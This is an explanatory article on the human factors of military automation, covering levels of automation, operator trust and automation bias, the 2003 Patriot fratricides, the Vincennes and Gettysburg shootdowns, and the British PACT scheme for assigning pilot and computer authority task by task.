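# Human factors of military automation and autonomy in allied defence doctrine

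## Automation, autonomy and the operator: the basic concepts

Human factors research studies how people work with machines and procedures, and how to design both so that people work well. The field took shape during the Second World War, when British and American psychologists examined why trained pilots pulled the wrong lever and why radar watchkeepers missed submarines. Researchers use laboratory experiments, simulator trials and accident studies. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, name training, procedures, design and automation as the field's main remedies.

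Armed forces have reason to fund this work because a vehicle without a crew still needs people to run it, and people are scarce. In a seven-nation study of uncrewed vehicles for NATO, *Two Chapters of Technical Report* (Draper, Reising and Taylor, 2006) assumed that no system is truly uninhabited. It gave the example of moving from three operators running one vehicle to one operator running three, which is only possible if the machine takes over much of the thinking. Network-centric warfare, the plan to link sensors, headquarters and weapons in one data network, raised the same concern. According to *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* (Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan), the US Defense Department recognised that it understood too little about human decision making to get the full benefit. Automation also affects the jobs that remain. By 1983, the National Research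 Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* had noted that many new posts combined very high responsibility with very little to do.

### Automation and autonomy

Automation is the use of a machine to carry out a function that a person used to perform or could perform. Autonomy is a system's capacity to choose its own actions towards a goal, within limits that people have set, without step-by-step instruction. Patriot, the US Army's surface-to-air missile system, is highly automated and, depending on its mode, has some autonomy.

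A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a set of launchers and a control shelter where a small crew sits at consoles. The computer's calculation of where an interceptor will meet an incoming missile is an example of automation. Anti-aircraft crews once did the same calculation with plotting tables and mechanical predictors, and it involves no choice of target. In the battery's automatic mode, the computer also selects which object to fire at and when, after the crew has specified the area to defend and what kinds of object count as targets.

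Draper and colleagues define autonomy more briefly, as the capability to make decisions, and add that one must then ask which decisions, under what constraints and with what authority. They describe a swarm of drones whose operator sends it to loiter over a stretch of territory and destroy any enemy missile batteries it finds, without giving it their coordinates. The swarm differs from Patriot in degree, since people set the goal and the limits for both, but the swarm does more of the task on its own.

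The operator is the person who activates, supervises or directs the system, in this case the crew member at the console. The commander who authorises its use is usually someone else, and may be far away. US policy distinguishes two classes of weapon, and Patriot can fall into either. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A decision support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets while a person formally decides, and it need not be connected to a weapon.

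### Ten levels, four stages

In 1978, two engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed a ten-level scale of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). They were writing about remotely controlled underwater vehicles with sensors and mechanical arms, and about how much of a job the person on the surface should hand to the computer. Later writers mostly use the version of the scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). Its levels are roughly as follows.

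| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
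| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides |
| 10 | Decides and acts on everything, ignoring the person |

The important step is from level 5, where the machine waits for the operator's approval, to level 6, where it goes ahead unless the operator objects.

However, a single number describes a task with several parts poorly, and the scale mainly covers choosing an action and carrying it out. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore used a simple model of how people process information to divide a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. A designer can set the level of automation for each stage independently.

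In Patriot, acquisition is almost wholly automatic. The radar searches its sector and the computer turns the echoes into tracks, the moving symbols on the crew's screens. Analysis is nearly as automated. The computer compares each track's speed, height and path with stored profiles, takes account of any reply to an electronic identification query, attaches a label such as "ballistic missile" or "friendly aircraft", and ranks the tracks by threat. An operator can overrule a label, but only after noticing that it is wrong. At the decision stage, the crew chooses between two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer proposes an engagement and waits for approval, which is level 5. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it in time, which is level 6. Implementation, meaning the launch and most of the guidance, is also automatic, because an interceptor flies too fast for anyone to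 steer by hand.

Switching from automatic to semi-automatic mode changes one of the four stages. The operator must now approve each shot, but the computer still finds, labels and ranks the targets. If a label is wrong, the approval may well be wrong too, and a rule that covers only the final decision does not address that risk.

Parasuraman and colleagues want designers to choose the level of automation for each stage by looking first at how it affects the people who work with it, and then at the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong outcome, because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Draper and colleagues offer a similar rule of thumb. High levels suit rigid tasks that need no flexibility and seldom go wrong. They suit command decisions badly, because designers fix a decision algorithm early and it then cannot cope with circumstances that nobody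 foresaw, a weakness engineers call brittleness. Experimenters have since tested the four-stage model with imperfect decision aids. Some of the Pentagon's own advisers have objected that levels of autonomy mislead designers, but the vocabulary remains in use.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers usually reduce the scale to three positions. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, a person can watch the system and stop it. With a human out of the loop, a person can do neither once the system is running. The operator of a Patriot system is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode.

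Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. Draper and colleagues expect operators to be "in the loop in some fashion" in every uncrewed system, and they apply the phrase both to the person who makes the final decision to engage a target and to a supervisor who oversees an automated vehicle. Psychologists speak of an out-of-the-loop problem when an operator has lost track of what the automation is doing, which can happen even when the operator is formally in the loop. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examines a proposed remedy, choosing intermediate levels of automation that keep the operator involved in the work.

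Such an operator has lost situation awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: noticing what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. At the first level, a Patriot operator sees a new track. At the second, the operator recognises it as a transport aircraft that has strayed from its planned route, and at the third foresees that it will cross the defended area in two minutes. Draper and colleagues say that anyone taking over control of an uncrewed vehicle should aim for the third level before the handover, and should have situation awareness at least as good as that of the person giving up control.

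Draper and colleagues conclude that automation does not in itself lower workload, the demand that a task makes on a person's limited attention. The operator now has to watch both the vehicle and the automation that controls it, which may be harder mental work than physical control. In an older study, by Ephrath in 1980, the whole system performed worse with computer aid. The operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

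### Trust, misuse and disuse

An operator cannot check everything, so much depends on trust. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. It distinguishes this attitude from reliance, which is behaviour. An operator may trust an aid and still not use it, for instance because there is no time to switch it on. How often people use a system is therefore a poor measure of whether they trust it.

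Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do in the conditions at hand. Overtrust exceeds that capability, and distrust falls short of it. Lee and See add two finer measures, which matter for a weapon with several modes. Resolution is how closely trust follows changes in capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in the machine's performance produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions. A Patriot operator with high specificity might rely on the radar's position for a track but doubt the computer's label for it.

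Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished between the misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, as when operators in some paper mills rejected their automated controllers. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product. It can lead to both misuse and disuse. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a US Army Research Laboratory report, starts from the finding that operators often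 under-use automated aids and also rely on them too much.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, partly because even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms when the real event is rare. Suppose that a warning system detects 99 per cent of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones, and that one track in a thousand is hostile. Out of 100,000 tracks, 99 of the 100 hostile ones set off the alarm, and so do 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only about 9 per cent of the alarms are genuine, although the system could fairly be described as 99 per cent accurate, and an operator has good reason to learn to ignore it. The figures are invented, but Parasuraman and Riley identify the same mechanism, in which designers set the trade-off between false alarms and missed detections without considering how rare the real event is.

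Automation bias is the form of misuse that matters most for targeting. Operators with this bias follow a machine's output, or miss what it does not flag, because they do not check other evidence. For example, an operator might approve an engagement because the screen labels a contact as a missile, or overlook a real missile because no alarm sounded.

The usual remedy is transparency, meaning that a system shows its operator its aims, reasoning, expected results and uncertainty. Draper and colleagues ask for displays that give the reasons for a recommendation and also let the operator assess the situation independently of it. The second requirement is harder to meet, because an explanation from the same computer, based on the same sensor data, is not independent evidence. Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, doubt that information alone is enough. They argue that too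 many options and too much data tire people, who may then hand over both the work and their sense of responsibility for it to the machine. They propose also judging a machine by its "responsivity", roughly its ability to anticipate its human partner's needs and respond usefully as the situation changes. The Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office supports a pilot project to build a test for this. The criteria are preliminary, and a planned trial with human participants had not yet taken place when Chiou and Lee wrote.

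### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about industrial plants, ties these concepts together. It begins with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and wants to remove him. The designer automates whatever he can and leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that he could not think how to automate, often with little support. The two main tasks are to monitor the automatic system and to take over when it fails.

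An operator needs skill to take over from an automated system, and skill decays without use. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long spell of watching a computer do this, the experienced operator may do no better than a novice. He will be taking over when something has gone wrong and the situation probably calls for unusual actions. People also retrieve knowledge well only if they use it often. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

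Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must intervene suddenly has not had this time and has to decide with very little information.

Monitoring is no easier. Wartime and post-war vigilance experiments showed that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Alarms can help, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write numbers down without taking them in. When a computer decides faster than a person and considers more factors, nobody can check in real time that its decisions are correct. The operator can at most judge whether they look acceptable.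 If the computer was installed because human judgement was not good enough, it is hard to see on what basis the operator is supposed to do this, and Bainbridge calls the task impossible.

She recommends that operators control the process by hand for part of each shift or practise on simulators. She also argues that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault will hide it until it is beyond control. If people must follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should decide by methods and at a speed that they can follow, even if that is less efficient. For failures that unfold within seconds, she relies on automatic response alone. Where no reliable response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says that nobody should build the process. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention,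 may therefore need the most operator training.

Bainbridge drew on other people's experiments, and her cases came from process control and the flight deck, so applying her argument to weapons requires a further inference. That inference seems reasonable for air defence, where a crew may watch ordinary traffic for weeks and then have a minute in which to judge. It is less clear for systems whose operators intervene all day, since Bainbridge herself noted that frequent alarms keep people in practice. Hollnagel and Dekker have applied the idea to human factors engineering, whose remedies can also worsen the problem they address. This might happen with procedures, as Bainbridge remarked that it is ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

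### What counts as allied doctrine

This research applies to rules from the United States, Britain, France, Australia and NATO. The first three countries are among NATO's 32 members. Australia is not, but it works closely with NATO and has had a security treaty with the United States since 1951.

Allied defence documents differ considerably in how binding they are. A directive is an order within a government department. The US directive on autonomy in weapon systems obliges the armed services and the department's officials to follow set procedures, though the department can also grant waivers or rewrite the directive. A policy states what a government intends and what it will accept, and it usually takes effect through more detailed internal rules. Principles, such as NATO's for the responsible use of AI, are commitments that member states endorse and carry out by their own means, with no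 one to enforce them. Operational doctrine sets out how forces should plan and fight. It has authority, but commanders apply it with judgement. Soldiers tend to use the word "doctrine" only for this last kind, but in its broader sense it covers all four. None of these documents is a statute or a treaty, and the law of armed conflict binds the states concerned whatever the documents contain.

Five questions from the research can be put to any of them.

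1. Who assigns functions to the machine? Designers once gave people whatever was left over, and later used "Fitts lists" of what humans and machines each do best, after the psychologist Paul Fitts. Chiou and Lee think that such lists work in orderly settings like a production line and fail where conditions keep changing. A rule may leave the choice to the manufacturer, the military buyer, the commander or the operator, or may not mention it.

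2. Does the operator have the time, information and means to intervene? A veto that lasts five seconds is worth little to someone who needs a minute to understand the picture.

3. How is trust matched to reliability? Somebody has to measure how the system performs in the conditions where it will fight, and operators have to learn the result, including when it changes.

4. What training is required? On Bainbridge's argument, familiarity with the controls is not enough, and the operator needs regular practice in taking over when the machine is wrong.

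5. Must operator and machine be tested together? Ephrath's operators did worse with a computer's help than without it, and no test of the computer alone would have revealed this.

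## Patriot missiles and the friendly aircraft shot down in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a Royal Air Force Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the three men in them. Both times, the computer reported an enemy missile that did not exist, and a trained crew was at the consoles.

The Patriot batteries were deployed to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, they had no assigned role against aircraft. But they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions. The United States deployed up to 40 batteries and four coalition partners deployed another 22, beneath very heavy friendly air traffic.

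### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. At 2.48 in the morning, local time, it had just begun its descent and was a little below 18,000 feet. (British documents give the date as 22 March, because they use Greenwich time.)

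A Patriot crew near the aircraft's route was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared on the screen for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. An IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a coded radio signal to which a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically, got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. Their rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they did. The Patriot missile killed the aircraft's pilot and navigator instantly.

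The missing IFF reply was hardly independent evidence for the label on the screen, though it must have looked like confirmation. Patriot's software already treated the lack of a reply as one of the signs of a hostile missile, along with the flight profile, so an operator who grew more confident in the label because of the missing reply was counting the same fact twice.

The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Ground crew had tested the encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches at the proper times. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used a simpler unencrypted mode, Mode 1, but the battery did not have the codes for it.

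Several people could have prevented the launch. The Patriot crew could have waited, and the board thought the computer would then probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had taught them to recognise generic threats, but had taught them little about false alarms. Battalion headquarters had a wider view of the airspace, but the crew could reach it only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery because their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Tornado's crew could have followed the procedure for an aircraft without IFF if they had known that theirs was not working. Planners could have taken the Patriot sites into account when routing returning aircraft.

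The board also criticised the software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile, which were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. They could have been based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. US Central Command, which ran the war, reached a narrower conclusion. Its investigators found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, and found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The two findings are compatible, and together they are more worrying than a finding of carelessness, because a crew that followed its rules and training still killed two allies.

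### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how batteries left their computers in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's effort to improve operators' vigilance after the two shootdowns.

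On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back from a mission near Karbala, south of Baghdad. More than a thousand aircraft flew over Iraq every day. UPI (2003) reported that in his last e-mail home he had named American Patriot missiles as one of his main worries.

In Hawley's account, the system displayed an incoming ballistic missile, a false track that investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, who supervised several batteries from battalion headquarters, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only that the batteries should prepare, but they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. On the ten-level scale, the order would have been safe at level 5, where the computer waits for approval, but the batteries were working at level 6.

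The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type that carries its own seeker and destroys its target by hitting it. It searched for a ballistic missile and found White's aircraft instead. Hawley has never believed the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18, because they had fired at a target the system had classified as a ballistic missile.

Hawley gives no figure for how long the director had, though he says there is often too little time against a ballistic missile to ask the Air Force for permission. The director could have left the launchers on standby, and the interceptor could still have been aborted in flight. An Army board thought there had been enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley regards this as hindsight. The director had either not known the batteries' mode or had forgotten it under pressure, and the crews had done what the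 Army trained them to do.

Central Command's published findings only partly match this account. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported that the investigation traced the loss to operators at two Patriot batteries, and that the findings took more than 20 months to appear. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the official summary stated that both batteries had mistaken White's jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had broken launch procedures, but did not explain how. Misidentifying a real aircraft is a different fault from displaying a track where nothing exists, and tighter classification criteria would help mainly with misidentification. Hawley's version is more detailed and he spoke to the investigators, but it is one insider's account, written 14 years later.

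### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board studied Patriot's performance for ten months and published a short summary of its classified report. It found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that Patriot, the Air Force's airborne radar aircraft and the Navy's ships shared far less data than people tended to assume, so that a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, it criticised the Army for operating Patriot largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of war Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The Board put the ratio of friends to enemies at 4,000 to 1.

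The earlier illustration of false alarms assumed one hostile track in a thousand, and here enemies were rarer still. If *M* is the number of missiles, *A* the number of friendly sorties, *d* the chance that the software recognises a missile and *f* the chance that it labels a friendly sortie as one, then

share of alarms that are genuine = *dM* / (*dM* + *fA*)

The following illustration uses the real numbers of missiles and sorties but invented error rates. It assumes that the software recognises all nine missiles.

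| Friendly sorties labelled as missiles | False alarms | Genuine alarms | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 9 | 69% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 9 | 82% |

If the software mislabels one friendly sortie in a thousand, about four in five of its alarms will be false. For at least half of its alarms to be genuine, it could mislabel no more than about one friendly sortie in 4,600.

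The last row matches what happened. Hawley counts 11 engagements, two of them (18 per cent) against friendly aircraft. He calls all 11 ballistic missile engagements, although the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. His total agrees with the Defense Science Board's count of nine missiles plus the two aircraft. Two errors in 41,000 sorties therefore made up nearly a fifth of the engagements. Sorties are only a rough unit here, because many flights never came near a battery while others passed several. The Board thought Patriot radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Also, if Hawley is right about the false track, the F/A-18 does not fit the formula's definition of a mislabelled aircraft.

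An independent IFF check that correctly cleared nine out of ten mislabelled aircraft would cut the 41 false alarms in the second row to about four. This reduction depends on IFF failing independently of the classifier. In the Tornado's case it did not, because the dead transponder helped produce the wrong label.

The problem in the bottom row is different, because a crew whose system makes one such error in 20,000 flights may never see one before they have to catch one. A more accurate classifier gives its operators less practice at questioning it. Hawley also observes that long periods of successful operation make operators complacent, so they stop making checks they would otherwise make.

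### Trust, drills and the "warm body"

An engineer at Patriot's manufacturer told Hawley that they had adapted the engagement logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, an anti-ballistic missile system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to intercept a nuclear attack at the edge of space, where there was little to confuse with a warhead and commanders would accept almost any risk. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among aircraft. Early studies in which Hawley took part suggested that its algorithms were too brittle to use against aircraft, and the Army told units not to use the automatic mode when it fielded the system in 1984.

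In the Gulf War of 1991, crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scud missiles. Anecdotal reports described near misses with friendly aircraft, but none were shot down, and the Army came home with great confidence in the system. It then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning against this, but he says it had no effect.

Hawley thinks the Army had made three mistakes by 2003. One was telling crews to trust the system without question. Human factors researchers call such overreliance "misuse", and experimenters have also produced it in the laboratory. Another was training crews to pass a certification and join the duty roster. The Army's own board of inquiry later criticised the emphasis on "rote drills" over critical thinking. Hawley adds that such drills make operators as brittle as the software, and so a poor backup in exactly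 the cases where one is needed.

The third mistake concerned supervision. For about 20 years, air and missile defence systems had been required to have "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. In Hawley's experience, developers and commanders thought they met this requirement if there was "a warm body" at the console. In automatic mode, the operators had few chances to influence an engagement other than by stopping it. He concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect a fully automated one. He also doubts that any training is adequate, because people are poor at staying alert through long quiet periods and then intervening well. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, had described the problem to the laboratory in an e-mail as nearly 24 hours of boredom followed by one minute of panic.

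Hawley is not a neutral witness, because he had warned the Army. He reports with some satisfaction that a member of the investigating team told him his 1992 paper had predicted everything. The paper remained unpublished until 2005, and he admits that human factors specialists can predict the kinds of error that will occur but not when or how many. Still, the British board and the Defense Science Board also criticised the training and the reliance on the software. His account is thinnest on equipment. The British board's findings indicate that a working Mode 4 transponder would have saved the Tornado, however badly the Army had trained the Patriot crew.

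### The case for automation

The obvious defence of the Army is that Patriot did its main job. The Defense Science Board judged that it had intercepted eight of the nine ballistic missiles and probably the ninth as well, and none of them caused any damage or deaths among coalition forces. One missile landing on a crowded camp could have killed many more people than the two mistakes did. Hawley accepts most of this. A ballistic missile engagement is too fast and too complex for a person to conduct step by step, and if many missiles arrive together, operators who trust the automation too little may be overwhelmed. (The US directive on autonomy in weapon systems exempts supervised defences against such attacks from its senior-level review.)

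This is a good argument for engaging ballistic missiles automatically, but it does not justify how the two aircraft were shot down. The system mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile aimed at the battery, and the crew had a minute to act. Waiting would have put their lives at some risk, but the British board's criticism of the broad criteria suggests that this risk was smaller than the software made it appear. In the case of the F/A-18, commanders had already accepted some delay by putting launchers on standby. A separate order to fire would have taken a few more seconds and exposed the misunderstanding. The Defense Science Board called the missile defence a substantial success but still recommended giving operators more control.

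Nobody knows how much a stricter firing rule would have weakened missile defence. After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which has operational control of the Army's Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriot did not fire again in that campaign. Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, which Hawley attributes to luck.

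### When people misread the picture

More operator control also depends on operators reading the situation correctly. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled airliner crossing the Persian Gulf, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, the US Navy's computerised air defence system, and was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The Navy's investigation, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found from the ship's recordings that the airliner had been climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code, although crew members had reported a fighter descending towards them.

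Fogarty thought that stress and an expectation of attack had led the *Vincennes* crew to distort the data without realising it. A military IFF code did mislead them, but it probably came from another aircraft at the airport the airliner had left. The displays also made the task harder, since operators had to work out from successive numbers whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. But the essential information was available and correct. The case is therefore the reverse of the Tornado shootdown, in which the Patriot crew accepted a wrong label, and a rule that simply gave people more of the decision would not have prevented it. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, examines the airliner and Patriot shootdowns together to understand the operator's role in targeting.

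A more recent case combines the two kinds of failure. Shortly before two in the morning on 22 December 2024, USS *Gettysburg*, an Aegis cruiser of the same class as *Vincennes*, fired at two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The carrier's aircraft had attacked the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, and the Houthis had responded sooner than expected with drones and cruise missiles. The two men in the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

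The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), drawing on the Navy's 152-page investigation, reports that Link 16, the data network that connects ships and aircraft, had failed for about three hours that evening, and that the ship's IFF had been breaking down for weeks. The watch believed that both were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed. According to The Washington Times (2025), the shift had changed while the jets were on their way back, and the new operators did not know about the IFF fault. An aircraft's failure to answer an IFF query is suspicious only if the IFF is working. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and that the radar aircraft overhead was also having problems.

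Even so, the investigators concluded that the commanding officer's decision to shoot was wrong given the information he had. Several pieces of evidence pointed to friendly aircraft. He had lost situation awareness, and his team could not help him regain it. After someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, according to Marine Corps Times.

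In its public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy blamed a lack of joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group. *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the other ships. The summary does not mention the equipment, although officers told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships too and that the Navy had since spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives. Both the repairs and the training were needed, because the operators had a broken IFF and nobody corrected their commander.

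### What the Army changed

Hawley credits the Army with several changes after 2003. He considers the most important to be its acceptance that Patriot can be wrong. The Army also added oversight to the decisions that lead to a launch and included incidents like those of 2003 in its training. Instructors teach operators to query the system to confirm or reject its labels, which the crew that shot down the Tornado had not learned to do. When Hawley wrote in 2017, the Air Force still held authority over every Patriot launch.

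He did not think this was enough. The Army had mostly added new material to old courses without making them much longer, and he considered the training too short for such a complex job. Crews learn when to trust a system by working through difficult cases with it, but the Army's personnel practices moved people on before they became proficient. The Defense Department made matters worse by the way it bought weapons. It fixed detailed requirements at the start and left most serious evaluation until a system was nearly complete, when there was rarely time or money to redesign it around what operators could do. He reports that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of Patriot's software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script and crews met situations they had not trained for.

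## NATO and British research on who decides in uncrewed vehicles

The order that led to Lieutenant White's death would have been harmless if Patriot had been in its other firing mode. By then British defence scientists had developed a finer-grained scheme, in which a pilot decides before take-off how much authority the computer will have over each task. They designed it for fast jets, and NATO researchers took it up for uncrewed vehicles several years before governments wrote most of their current rules on autonomous weapons.

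### Taylor's levels of authority

Fast-jet pilots sometimes black out under high acceleration or lose their sense of which way is up. From the late 1980s, researchers considered a "safety net", a system that would detect an incapacitated pilot and fly the aircraft until he recovered. Aircrew gave the idea guarded acceptance, but overriding the pilot's authority "proved hard to sell", according to *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, a paper by Taylor, Brown and Dickson for a NATO symposium in 2002. Robert Taylor worked at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the British defence ministry's research agency. In a project called the Cognitive Cockpit, he and his colleagues developed a solution in which the pilot agreed in advance to whatever the computer might do.

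They called the scheme PACT, for pilot authorisation and control of tasks. The pilot makes a set of "contracts" (a term borrowed from air defence crews) with the computer. Each contract sets a level for one task and the conditions under which that level may change. The computer becomes responsible for carrying out the task, and the pilot keeps authority over it.

| Level | What the computer does | What the pilot does |
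|---|---|---|
| Commanded (0) | Nothing | Does the task alone |
| At call (1) | Advises, but only when asked | Asks if necessary, decides and acts |
| Advisory (2) | Advises without being asked | Accepts the advice or not, and acts |
| In support (3) | Advises, and acts if authorised | Authorises the action |
| Direct support (4) | Announces an action and takes it unless stopped | Can revoke the action |
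| Automatic (5) | Does the whole task | Monitors, and can interrupt |

The names of the four middle levels come from army terms for the support one unit gives another. Taylor and colleagues wanted few enough levels for a pilot to understand and control them in flight. The step from level 3 to level 4, where the pilot's silence begins to count as consent, matches the step from 5 to 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

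Pilots can set the levels as standing preferences or while planning a mission, and can change them in the air by voice, touch screen or buttons on the throttle and stick. The computer can also change them, but only under rules the pilot has accepted beforehand. One part of the system monitors the aircraft and its surroundings and recommends actions. Another estimates the pilot's state from brain activity, heart rate, gaze and use of the controls. A third compares both with the mission plan and adjusts the levels under those rules.

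### One mission under PACT

Taylor and colleagues illustrate the scheme with an imaginary mission set between 2015 and 2020. A single jet has bombed an airfield and is flying home at 450 knots, 100 to 300 feet above the ground, when its sensors detect the radar of an SA-8, a mobile anti-aircraft missile system.

Each step in the computer's plan has its own level. Jamming the radar is at level 3, so the computer proposes it and the pilot accepts. A turn across the radar's line of sight is at level 2, so the computer recommends it and the pilot flies it. Releasing chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses radar, is normally at level 5, but the contract lowers it to level 4 when less than 30 per cent of the chaff is left, as it is now. The computer therefore announces the release and gives the pilot a moment to cancel. Switching off the jammer afterwards is at level 5.

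The chaff dispenser then fails, and the pilot looks down to restart it as a missile approaches. Flares, at level 5, fire automatically. The monitoring software detects that he is looking at the chaff controls and repeats a spoken warning until he acknowledges it. The aircraft begins to evade automatically, but he interrupts the manoeuvre by turning sharply himself five seconds before impact. This missile explodes 200 metres away, but a second explodes much closer, causing a fuel leak and damaging the cabin pressurisation. The aircraft therefore cannot climb above 20,000 feet.

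Choosing a new route is at level 2. The computer offers two routes and recommends one, and the pilot asks for details and accepts it. Then he stops responding. He keeps his eyes on the map and does not drop his empty fuel tanks as advised. The aircraft is losing height, but he does not climb or turn. Under the rules he agreed to before take-off, the computer raises flight control from level 1 to level 2 and tells him to check his altitude. It also raises ground collision avoidance from level 2 to level 3. The pilot acknowledges, looks again at the route and begins to climb.

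The new route will cross the range of another missile system, so the computer raises the level for electronic countermeasures and flares from 3 to 4. It also lowers the level for missile avoidance manoeuvres from 3 to 2, because hard turns burn fuel that the aircraft no longer has. When the pilot asks why the levels have changed, the display shows reduced pilot capacity as the reason.

That last adjustment shows the advantage of setting authority task by task. A single switch from manual to automatic would have given the computer control of the evasive turns as well as the flares. But the pilot has to remember a dozen or so settings, and know for each whether doing nothing counts as consent or refusal, whereas Patriot's director had to remember only one mode. Taylor and colleagues rely on displays and spoken messages to keep the pilot informed, but in their storyboard the computer announces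 five changes of level just after classifying the pilot as overloaded.

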